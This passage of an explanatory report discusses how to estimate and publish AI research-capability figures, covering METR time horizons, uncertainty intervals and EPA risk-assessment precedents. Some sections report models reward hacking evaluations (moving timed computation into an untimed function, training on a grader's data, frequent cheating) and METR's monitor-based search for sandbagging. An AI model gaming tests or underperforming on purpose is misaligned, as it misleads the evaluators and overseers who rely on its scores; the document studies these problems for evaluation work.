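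Time limits are a common reason for a low result. In an outside test, Mythos Preview had to rediscover five key insights from an unpublished machine learning project. It found four, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. Because the task takes a long time to run and the testers had time for only a limited number of experiments, Anthropic calls the results a lower bound. The testers also blamed the model's poor judgment about which ideas were good, insufficient testing of hypotheses, and overconfident conclusions, so more time might not have produced the fifth insight.

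Ordinary bugs can have the same effect. Anthropic found that its test software had been limiting models to 200,000 tokens of context, the text a model can take into account at once, even when they could handle a million. It reran the tests for Opus 4.6 and published the corrected scores. The corrections did not affect its earlier decisions.

People may also learn to use the model better after the test. Anthropic asked 18 staff whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it already could, and four more thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolds. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the question with the respondents. It also doubted that better elicitation would fix the model's tendency to give confident wrong answers, which several employees had already spent months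 working on.

The hardest case to exclude is *sandbagging*, when a model deliberately underperforms. METR looked for it in 81 records of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's written reasoning, using an automated monitor and human reviewers. The monitor raised seven alarms, and the reviewers judged them all false. In an earlier test, the same monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. METR acknowledged that it might not find direct evidence even if the model were sandbagging. It gave more weight to the model's results matching the trend from earlier models and the model's scores on other benchmarks.

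### Why an upper bound can be too high

Mythos Preview found two reward hacks that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In one test, the model had to speed up the training of a language model. It found a function that was not timed and moved all the relevant computation there, so the timed part only had to look up the answer. In a forecasting test, it found the data the grader would use to score it and trained its forecasting model on that data. Anthropic left these runs out of the final scores, and staff checked every top-scoring run by hand.

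Leaving such runs out is only one of the options, and the choice can matter more than anything else in the evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual scaffold. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways from the same data:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours |
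| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement, and the statistical ranges around the first two are very wide. Counting a run as a failure because the model cheated can make the result too low, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving out the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. The best remedy is to fix the task and run it again, but testers often lack the time to do this before a release.

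Correcting an estimate for cheating is easier than correcting it for the tidiness of benchmark tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most real work depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with the code and other people's preferences. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when testers judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. It has also seen agents solve hour-long coding problems but make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR therefore treats its benchmark results as rough upper bounds on what models can do in practice.

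The human times are also on the high side. METR's testers are skilled, but they start each task without background knowledge, so a "two-hour task" takes a new hire two hours and may take an experienced employee less.

The gap between tidy and untidy work remained in late 2026. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that call for judgment in METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

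A single test can both understate and overstate a model's research capability. Mythos Preview had too little time to find the fifth insight, but Anthropic notes that the task was unusually well suited to AI because it had a clear goal, fast feedback and little dependence on other code. Nobody knows whether the two errors cancel out, so a developer should report both.

### Allowing for later improvement

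METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the fullest attempt to add a margin for what testers cannot yet see. METR first asked OpenAI to confirm that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to drastically improve performance. OpenAI confirmed this, but METR could not independently verify it.

METR then estimated how far OpenAI's models might improve over the next six months. It calculated a range of plausible growth rates from past models and projected each one forward. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use 60 days earlier, which adds 60 days of growth to the projection. The 97.5th percentile of the results was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Other reasonable methods gave somewhat different answers, so METR set its final upper bound at 20 hours. It judged that even 20 hours would be too little to make AI researchers ten times as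 fast, the level of danger it was testing for.

This margin covers new models as well as better use of the old one, so the 20 hours is an upper bound on what OpenAI might have within six months, not on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max itself. The estimate assumes no major breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power.

The forecast is hard to check. In June 2026, shortly after the six months ended, GPT-5.6 Sol was still under 20 hours by METR's standard scoring but far over by either of the other scoring methods. METR had also warned by then that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, which limits the usefulness of a 20-hour upper bound.

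In its newest pre-release evaluation, of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic now, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development (METR, 2026). The testers had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, including a version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. They called the evaluation preliminary. Publishing the length of access lets readers judge how much elicitation the testers could have done. In its system card, Anthropic concluded that the model was far from substituting for its researchers and that the outside findings were consistent with this.

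### The conditions to state with each figure

A small difference in a test's format can hide an improvement between models. In its report on the model o3, OpenAI gave both o3 and its predecessor, o1, a score of 59% on a virology test in which models choose one answer. When the test's makers had the models identify every correct answer, which is harder, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against the STREAM standard. The standard lists 28 things a developer should report about chemical and biological tests, but most apply equally well to tests of AI research capability. None of the three reports gave full details of elicitation.

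The problem extends well beyond those reports. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined more than 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and test, outsiders supplied the settings 16.6% of the time and developers never did.

The international network's guide asks for many of the same details. It formally excludes tests of agents, which include most tests of AI research, but notes that many of its practices apply to them too. Taken together, the three documents and the cases above suggest stating these conditions with both the upper-bound and the realistic estimate:

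| Condition | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, the provider running it, and whether its safeguards were on |
| Scaffold and tools | Which scaffold, how it differs from the one staff use, and whether the model had internet access |
| Limits | Time, tokens, context length and reasoning effort (how much the model reasons before answering) |
| Attempts | Runs per task, and whether the figure is an average, a median or a best result |
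| Scoring | Who or what graded the work, and how testers treated cheating and faulty tasks |
| Elicitation | What testers changed, which tasks they tuned on, and what they tried and dropped |
| Human comparison | Who the humans were, and whether they had the same tools, time and instructions |

STREAM also asks for results under alternative conditions, and changing one condition at a time provides these. A developer that wants to keep a scaffold secret can still publish the scaffold's effect on the score, as Anthropic did with the kernel task. The realistic estimate needs a date, because working conditions change. It also needs evidence, such as usage logs, that staff work the way it assumes.

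## Putting a range around each estimate

Two teams could test the same model under identical conditions and still report different figures because one happened to pick tasks that suited the model. A range around the figure shows how much it could vary for such reasons. Most ranges cover only one or two sources of error, though, and readers who don't know which ones may trust the figure too much. METR's time horizon is a good example because METR has published its formula, its data and a good deal of criticism of its own method.

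### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). The version METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a human about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.

METR times skilled professionals on the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. For example, times of 1 hour and 4 hours give 2 hours, where an ordinary average would give 2.5. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates the time. The model then attempts each task, typically six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

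Next, METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are the values that best fit the results. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The exponent β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours, and METR's figures imply a β of about 0.6. With these values, the curve gives the model a 95% chance of success on a five-minute task, 82% on a one-hour task, 60% on a 6-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task.

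That slope is so gentle that, around the horizon, doubling the length of a task lowers the model's success rate by only ten percentage points. An error of ten points in the success rate on long tasks can therefore halve or double the horizon, and a handful of unusual tasks could cause an error of that size.

METR estimates the effect of such luck by *bootstrapping*, which simulates choosing the tasks again. The suite contains about 80 families of similar tasks. A computer draws families at random until it has as many as the suite contains, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each family, and attempts within each task, in the same way. Then it fits the curve again and records the new horizon. After many repetitions, METR drops the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of these horizons, and the range of those left is the 95% interval.

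For Claude Opus 4.5, this procedure gave a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval runs from the estimate divided by 2.7 to the estimate multiplied by 4.2. One of the method's main authors wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

### Why the interval is lopsided

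An interval can look lopsided in hours only because horizons vary by multiples. For example, a factor of 2 either way around 5 hours gives a range of 2.5 to 10 hours. Intervals for earlier models were roughly symmetric in multiples, but Opus 4.5's extends further upward even in multiples, because the suite had many tasks shorter than its horizon and few longer ones. The short tasks keep the lower end from falling far. The upper end is much higher because, when a redraw omits several long tasks the model failed, few failures remain to lower the curve, and it crosses 50% at a much longer task length.

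At that time the suite had only 14 tasks that would take a human 8 hours or more. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased this to 31 and enlarged the whole suite from 170 tasks to 228, which narrowed the intervals for recent models. But the interval was wide again for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 2.3 below the estimate and 5.5 above it. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so the part of the interval above 30 hours comes entirely from extending the curve beyond the data.

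A test is *saturated* when the best models pass so much of it that their scores no longer show which model is better. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

Comparisons between two models are slightly more certain than the estimate for either model. Models tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so an unlucky choice of tasks moves both horizon estimates in the same direction. Even so, according to the January note, there is little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

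### What the interval leaves out

Bootstrapping only resamples METR's own tasks and attempts. If the human times are wrong, or the curve has the wrong shape, every resample contains the same error. Poor elicitation, such as a badly chosen scaffold, likewise lowers the score in every resample.

In a March 2026 note, METR tried to measure several of these errors, mostly using Opus 4.6. In November, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler reanalysed the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). The last two rows below come from that reanalysis and the others from METR.

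| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon | Does the interval cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | Yes |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | No |
| Including tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 without them; usually within 5–10% for other models | Only partly |
| Random error in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible | No |
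| Ignoring human attempts that failed | 28–47% higher if counted | No |
| Systematic error in human times | A factor of 2.3 either way | No |

The shape of the curve matters because of very easy tasks. METR's formula predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a task of a few seconds or minutes, but models occasionally do. Fitting the curve to those failures makes its slope gentler, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the only change was to count failures as passes. Until March 2026, METR's calculation also mistakenly included an extra term that made all the slopes too gentle. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

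Random error in human times also tends to inflate the highest estimates. METR found that 80% of single human attempts fell within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. As a result, the tasks listed as longest are disproportionately ones whose length someone overestimated, and a model that passes them gets too much credit.

METR corrected for this by adding more noise, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes. Also using only private tasks lowered it to 5 hours 20 minutes, almost exactly the lower end of the published interval, and two other plausible curves gave slightly lower estimates. METR concludes that reasonable choices generally keep the estimate inside the interval. That is true, but two such choices together can move it to the interval's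 edge.

Counting failed human attempts would have the opposite effect. If an engineer gives up on a task after six hours, the task probably takes longer than six hours, but METR discards the attempt because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. The January note had already predicted that counting failures would lengthen the estimated task times, and ErnestScribbler's figure of 28–47% shows that the effect is large enough to cancel much of the correction for noise.

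A model's horizon also depends on which people are timed. The best engineers, including those at AI companies, would finish the tasks sooner than METR's testers, so measuring against them would shorten every model's horizon. A developer that wants to know whether a model can replace its own staff should therefore expect METR's figure to be too high.

### Disputes about the fit

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which the fitted curve gives a model an 80% chance of success. For Opus 4.6, that is only about 1 hour 10 minutes. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside reanalysis, argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Tasks that take humans equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. A model may have an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length but a lower chance on one picked at random,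 because the harder tasks lower its average chance of success more than the easier ones raise it.

METR's researchers agreed that the chance of success on a random task is what matters, but said their method already comes close to it because they fit the curve to every attempt on every task of a given length. The critic conceded that the original post had misdescribed METR's method. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, rather than a tenth as long. The statistician guessed that the critic had treated researchers' estimates of human times as measured times, which made errors in the estimates look like real differences in difficulty. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured times.

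Careful estimates of the 80% horizon therefore range from a tenth of METR's figure to double it. The two definitions agree at 50%, which is a good reason to use the 50% horizon as the headline figure. Horizons at higher reliability levels are even harder to measure. The January note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each band of task lengths, which is more than METR's entire suite contains.

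Another criticism is that the same proportional increase in the horizon can be harder at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, allowed difficulty to rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans. In their fit, difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian found that their curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's, and they recommend publishing diagnostic plots with every set of horizons.

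They do not challenge the exponential growth in METR's results, and the growth rate has held up better than the individual horizons. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. An error that makes all tasks look twice as long doubles every horizon but does not change the growth rate. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, because that would distort the measured lengths of long tasks more than short ones. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

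### Tasks unlike real work

The largest uncertainty is probably how well the tasks represent the work readers care about. Even among computer tasks, the January note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of the models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that led its general index of capabilities.

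*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found on its employees' tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's benchmark horizons are shaky because they are converted from scores on Epoch's index instead of taken from METR's measurements. But even if the figure of 33 were five times too high, the remaining gap would still exceed the distance from METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 to either end of its interval. A developer that reports a benchmark horizon as a realistic estimate of research ability therefore leaves out the biggest source of error if it gives only the bootstrap interval.

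### Ranges that come from a choice

Some ranges come from choices made in the analysis rather than from sampling. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that its models' capabilities were improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before. This *slope ratio* is the rate of improvement after a chosen date, the breakpoint, divided by the rate before it. Anthropic gave a range because different breakpoints produce different ratios.

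Suppose a company's models gain 4, 4, 4 and 12 points in four successive half-years. If the breakpoint is set after one year, the earlier rate is 4 points per half-year and the later rate is 8, for a ratio of 2. With the same data and method, moving the breakpoint six months later leaves the earlier rate at 4 but raises the later one to 12, for a ratio of 3.

A range of this kind is a *sensitivity range*. It has no confidence level, such as 95%, because nobody drew the breakpoints at random, and the true ratio could lie outside it. Each ratio also has its own sampling error, which can be large when only a few models come after the breakpoint. The developer should list the breakpoints it tried with the ratio for each, and say which one it prefers and why. This is especially important here because Anthropic's threshold involves a doubling of progress and the range includes 2. If the company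 chose the breakpoint after seeing the ratios, it could choose whether to report a ratio above or below 2. Even a ratio of 4.3 would not settle whether the threshold had been reached, since it measures the overall pace of progress and not AI's contribution.

Scoring rules can produce an even wider sensitivity range, as METR (2026) found when it treated cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol in three different ways.

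Forecasts have the same problem. The reanalysis that questioned the 80% horizons also fitted several growth curves, which matched past results equally well. With steady exponential growth, the 95% range for the arrival of the first model with a one-month horizon at 50% success was March 2028 to May 2029. An accelerating curve gave a central date of November 2027, before that range begins. The range for steady growth includes uncertainty about the growth rate, but not about whether growth is steady.

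### When the test is saturated

A saturated test can still show that a model has at least a certain level of ability. The stated minimum should be the lower end of the interval, not the central estimate. For Opus 4.6 on METR's suite, a developer could write "at least 5 hours" but not "at least 12 hours", because the true figure could easily be below 12.

A saturated test can show that a model has reached some level, but it can't provide a trustworthy upper end for the range. A company arguing that its model is still below a threshold therefore has to find harder tasks or rely on other evidence.

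METR updated its suite in November 2026 to include much longer tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues published the results with an appendix of diagnostics. Faisal (2026), relaying reporting by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month around the middle of 2027, well before the range that the earlier reanalysis calculated for steady growth. This comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

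METR now uses grades in words for work that a computer can't score. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing AI evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. A grade needs a range as much as a number does, and the simplest way to give one is to report how many graders chose each grade.

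### When the evidence is judgment

METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence, so the range depends partly on the evaluators' judgment. Mowshowitz labels the range a "CI", which can mean either a confidence interval, calculated from data, or a credible interval, which expresses belief. Developers should write out the full term and, for a credible interval, say whose belief it expresses.

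When a threshold falls inside a range, the developer should also give the probability that the true value is above it. A central estimate of 2 suggests about even odds that the pace had doubled. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the same METR report that Anthropic appears to have crossed its threshold already. A stated probability would have shown readers how far METR's evaluators agreed with that conclusion.

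Cotra's forecasts show a good format. In January 2026 she predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Because she gave percentiles, readers can compare her range with the working week reported in November, which is close to her upper figure. One forecast proves little, but a developer that recorded its forecasts and the results for several years could show how often its ranges had been too narrow.

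Averaging the ends of several experts' ranges can hide a disagreement. Suppose three people estimate researcher uplift at 1.2–1.8, 2–3 and 3–5. Averaging gives about 2.1–3.3, which excludes everything the first person thought likely and most of what the third did. It is better to ask each person separately, using a written definition of the quantity, and to publish all three ranges.

Whatever evidence it uses, a report should give the estimate, its range, what the range covers and the largest uncertainty it omits. For Opus 4.6, a developer could write: "On METR's software tasks, the model has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval covers chance in which tasks and attempts were sampled, but not the difference between these tasks and our researchers' daily work. That difference is the largest uncertainty, and it probably makes the figure too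 high."

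## Deciding whether to publish both estimates side by side

A developer that has a realistic estimate and an upper-bound estimate, each with its range, has to decide which to publish. The choice matters most when the company's capability threshold lies between the two, because a headline usually has room for only one figure, and the realistic estimate puts the company below the threshold while the upper bound puts it above.

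### Four policies

The most cautious policy is to publish only the upper bound. This works well when even capability at the upper bound would be too low to be dangerous, as in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It also leaves the company no lower number to quote.

Publishing only the realistic estimate suits readers who want to know what AI is doing for the company now. A realistic estimate is also easier to prove wrong than an upper bound. If a developer says that AI speeds up its research by a factor of 1.5, later evidence can show that the true factor was 1.1 or 2. An upper bound of 5 is consistent with both, so outsiders would struggle to show that it was a bad estimate.

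Publishing both estimates, each with its range, lets readers pick the figure that fits their decision. Readers can also learn from the gap between the estimates. If it is wide, better tools or more attempts could make the existing model much more useful without anyone training a new one.

The fourth policy is to draw up one shared set of figures and lead with a different figure for each audience. A regulatory filing might open with the upper bound and a customer summary with the realistic estimate, and both would print the full set below. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) gives some support for fitting the message to the reader, since it lists an audience's technical expertise, existing biases and trust among the factors that matter when explaining an uncertain risk. But the policy depends on everyone getting the full set. Anthropic's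 August 2026 risk report didn't meet that condition, because only the private version gave the central estimate.

### Why readers with different stakes want different figures

Suppose someone has to act on a single figure, and the cost of an error grows in proportion to its size. Each unit of underestimation costs U and each unit of overestimation costs O. She starts with a very low figure and raises it in small steps. A step saves her U per unit if the true value is higher than her figure, and costs her O per unit if it is lower. If F is the probability that the true value is lower, another step is worth taking as long as

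U × (1 − F) > O × F

The two sides are equal when F = U / (U + O), and she should stop there. The best single figure is therefore the U/(U + O) *quantile* of the distribution, the value that the truth has a U/(U + O) chance of falling below. This is the median if both errors are equally bad, and the 90th percentile if underestimating is nine times as bad as overestimating.

People who agree about the evidence can still want different figures from it. A government deciding how soon it needs staff who can test dangerous models has more to lose from an estimate that is too low, while a business about to sign a long contract that assumes next year's model will do its accounts has more to lose from one that is too high. A reader who sees only one figure cannot tell which situation its author had in mind.

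The best single figure to report depends on how harm grows with the size of the error. If harm rises with the square of the error, and overestimates and underestimates are equally bad, the best figure is the mean rather than a quantile. In either case, anyone who reports a single figure assumes something about the harm that mistakes cause, knowingly or not.

### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, a developer's capability threshold is a research speed-up of 2. The developer's evidence about the true speed-up gives a lognormal distribution with a median of 1.5 and a log standard deviation of 0.35. The logarithm of a lognormal quantity follows a bell curve, so the true speed-up is as likely to be above the median by a given factor as below it by the same factor.

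The 90th percentile of a bell curve is 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so the 90th percentile of the speed-up is

1.5 × e^(1.28 × 0.35) ≈ 2.35

The threshold of 2 is ln(2/1.5) / 0.35 ≈ 0.82 standard deviations above the middle. About 21% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the developer has about a 21% chance of being over its threshold.

The quantile rule gives these figures for people with different stakes:

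| Cost of underestimating compared with overestimating | Best single figure |
|---|---|
| One third as much | 1.18 |
| The same | 1.50 |
| 3 times as much | 1.90 |
| 9 times as much | 2.35 |

The best figure to report rises above 2 once underestimating is about 3.9 times as bad as overestimating. Two honest analysts could therefore use the same distribution but report figures on opposite sides of the threshold, because they weigh the two errors differently.

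To keep the example simple, suppose the developer uses the median as its realistic estimate and the 90th percentile as its upper bound. The four policies would then produce these statements:

| Policy | What the reader learns | What the reader is likely to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound only | "At most about 2.35 times" | The company has probably crossed its threshold. In fact there is a 79% chance that it has not. |
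| Realistic estimate only | "About 1.5 times" | The company is safely below its threshold. In fact there is a 21% chance that it is not. |
| Both, with ranges | "About 1.5 times, with an 80% range of 0.96 to 2.35. Our upper figure is 2.35, which has a 10% chance of being too low. The chance of more than 2 is 21%." | The company is probably below its threshold, but nobody should count on it. |
| Different lead figures | Regulators read 2.35 first and customers read 1.5 first. Both can find the full set below. | This depends on whether they read past the first line. |

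The 21% probability is more useful than either estimate to anyone asking about the threshold. In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to start extra safeguards, the loss from each kind of error is fixed, but the ratio between the losses still determines whether to act. Acting is worthwhile if missing a real crossing would be more than about 3.9 times as bad as a false alarm. A statistically trained reader who knew that 1.5 was the median and 2.35 the 90th percentile could work out the 21% by assuming a lognormal distribution. Most readers won't do this, so a developer that publishes both estimates should print the probability too.

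### Stacked caution in environmental regulation

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried both a lone upper bound and paired estimates. In the mid-1980s, its assessments of cancer-causing chemicals aimed for a "plausible upper bound", a figure the true risk would almost certainly not exceed. Officials deciding on regulations rarely saw a range or a most likely value. In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that this practice distorted decisions and might even leave the public less safe.

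Much of the trouble came from multiplying cautious assumptions. To estimate a cancer risk, the EPA multiplied the amount of a chemical in the environment by people's exposure to it and by the risk per unit of exposure, and it made cautious choices at each stage. For example, it often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, and it counted benign tumours in laboratory animals along with malignant ones. If an assessor multiplies five independent factors and sets each at twice its expected value, the result is 2^5, or 32, times the expected risk.

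Viscusi and Gayer (2015), in *Behavioral Public Choice*, report that in a large sample of sites in Superfund, the EPA's programme for cleaning up hazardous waste, more than two thirds of the agency's estimates for soil and groundwater were beyond the 99th percentile of the distribution of actual risk. They also calculate that if four inputs are all set at their 95th percentiles, the true risk has only about a 6 in a million chance of being as high as the estimate. But 6 in a million is the chance that all four inputs are extreme at once. Other combinations can produce an equally high risk, and if the inputs are lognormal with equal spreads, the chance is about 1 in 2,000, still far below the 1 in 20 that "95th percentile" suggests.

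In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US workplace-safety agency disputed the view in Congress that risk experts were too cautious and exaggerated risks.

An AI developer could easily stack assumptions in the same way. Suppose the speed-up in the invented example is the product of four independent factors with equally wide lognormal distributions. If the developer sets each factor at its 90th percentile and multiplies them, it gets a speed-up of about 3.7, but the 90th percentile of the product is 2.35. The true value has only about a 1 in 200 chance of exceeding 3.7. To avoid this, the developer can draw a random value for each factor, multiply the values, repeat this thousands of times, and take the 90th percentile of the results.

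Exaggeration does more harm when it is uneven, because it can distort comparisons between risks. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine two substances, the first truly twice as dangerous as the second. If assessors overestimate the first risk by a factor of 2 and the second by a factor of 10, the second will look 2.5 times as dangerous as the first, and officials will regulate the wrong one more strictly. Upper bounds from AI companies can mislead in the same way because each company chooses its own scaffolds, number of attempts and scoring. The company that works hardest to get the best out of its model may publish the highest figure and look the most dangerous. If regulators or customers react to that figure alone, companies have a reason to test less thoroughly.

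Nichols and Zeckhauser didn't think adding a range would be enough. An official who receives only a high and a low number has to decide which to believe, and that is a scientific question. They wanted scientists to attach probabilities to the estimates and officials to act on the expected value. Suppose a chemical has a 90% chance of posing a cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance of posing a risk of 1 in 10,000. The expected risk is about 2 in 100,000, which is a fifth of the cautious estimate but nearly twice the most likely one. If society fears cancer more than car accidents, they argued, it should give preventing cancer more weight in policy rather than change the risk estimate.

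Expected values suit cancer risks because the expected number of cases rises in proportion to everyone's risk. They are less useful for a capability threshold. The distribution in the invented example has an expected value of about 1.6, but decision-makers can't tell from that figure what to do about a 21% chance of having passed 2. Nichols and Zeckhauser's division of labour still makes sense. Assessors should supply the distribution, and decision-makers should supply the costs.

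The EPA changed its instructions in 1992. In new guidance, its deputy administrator, Henry Habicht, told assessors to identify important uncertainties and to describe both the central tendency and the high end of the risks that individuals face. The high end means roughly the most exposed tenth of the population.

### Why an AI upper bound is different

The EPA's two figures describe different people, so both can be true. Similarly, a realistic estimate of AI capability might describe an ordinary researcher with the usual tools, and the upper bound a well-funded team with the best available scaffold. This works only if someone could be in the conditions the upper bound assumes. The EPA's older estimates of "maximum individual risk" assumed a person who never left the most polluted spot from birth to death, even to go to work. METR's figure of more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol has a similar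 problem because it counted cheating as success, and an employer who gave the model a 270-hour task would want the work done honestly.

The direction of the error is also less certain in AI. The EPA's cautious choices nearly all pushed its estimates up, so critics could reasonably assume that the results were too high. An AI upper bound can also be too low, and more cautious arithmetic doesn't reliably fix this because the inputs don't include techniques that nobody has discovered. A developer can even make both mistakes by applying several generous conversions to a test score that poor elicitation made too low, in which case the final figure might be about right, but only by accident.

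Even with a good distribution, the upper figure depends heavily on the spread, which testers may know less well than the median. If the log standard deviation in the invented example were 0.5 instead of 0.35, the median would still be 1.5, but the 90th percentile would rise from 2.35 to 2.85 and the chance of exceeding the threshold of 2 would rise from 21% to 28%. If the developer couldn't tell which spread was right, it should report the upper figure as 2.35–2.85 and the chance of exceeding the threshold as 21–28%.

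The name "upper bound" adds to the problem because it sounds like a limit. A plain description of the conditions, such as "the best result our testers got in ten days with our strongest scaffold", is safer. Readers can then judge how easily someone else might do better.

One argument for exaggerating a risk is that a disaster that kills a thousand people at once is worse than a thousand separate deaths, so officials should plan around the worst case. Nichols and Zeckhauser, critics of the EPA, were sceptical of this, and pointed out that most environmental carcinogens cause a small number of scattered cases anyway. AI developers can't set the argument aside so easily, because the dangers that worry them are closer to a single large disaster. But Nichols and Zeckhauser also argued that even if a disaster is worse than the same number of separate deaths, that is no reason to inflate its probability,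 and this applies to AI too. A government that will do almost anything to avoid a catastrophe can act on a 21% chance, or a 2% chance, without anyone reporting it as 60%.

### How people use two numbers

The case for publishing both estimates depends on whether people can use them sensibly. Researchers have tested this for pollution, climate and intelligence forecasts, though the results may not fully apply to AI.

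*Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1991) reports a survey of 646 people recruited at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina. Each person imagined having to move to one of two areas that differed only in the risk of a disease caused by pollution. For Area A, two studies gave different risks, such as 110 and 240 cases of nerve disease per million people. For Area B, the risk was known exactly, and a computer adjusted it until the person thought the two areas equally good. In this example, someone who trusted both studies equally would have treated Area A's risk as 175 cases per million.

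| Order of the two figures | Average risk that people treated as equivalent | Weight on the higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| 110, then 240 | 191 | 62% |
| 240, then 110 | 170 | 46% |
| 110, then 240, with 240 described as the later study | 197 | 67% |
| 240, then 110, with 110 described as the later study | 159 | 38% |

The weights in the last column follow from the averages. For example, 191 is 62% of the way from 110 to 240. People gave more weight to whichever figure came second, even when nobody had told them it was newer.

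These averages combine two kinds of behaviour. Most people gave an answer near the middle, and the median in the first row was 180. But 13 of the 58 people in that group chose exactly 240, as if they hadn't seen the lower study. When the higher figure came first, only 1 of 29 people chose 240, and 4 chose 110.

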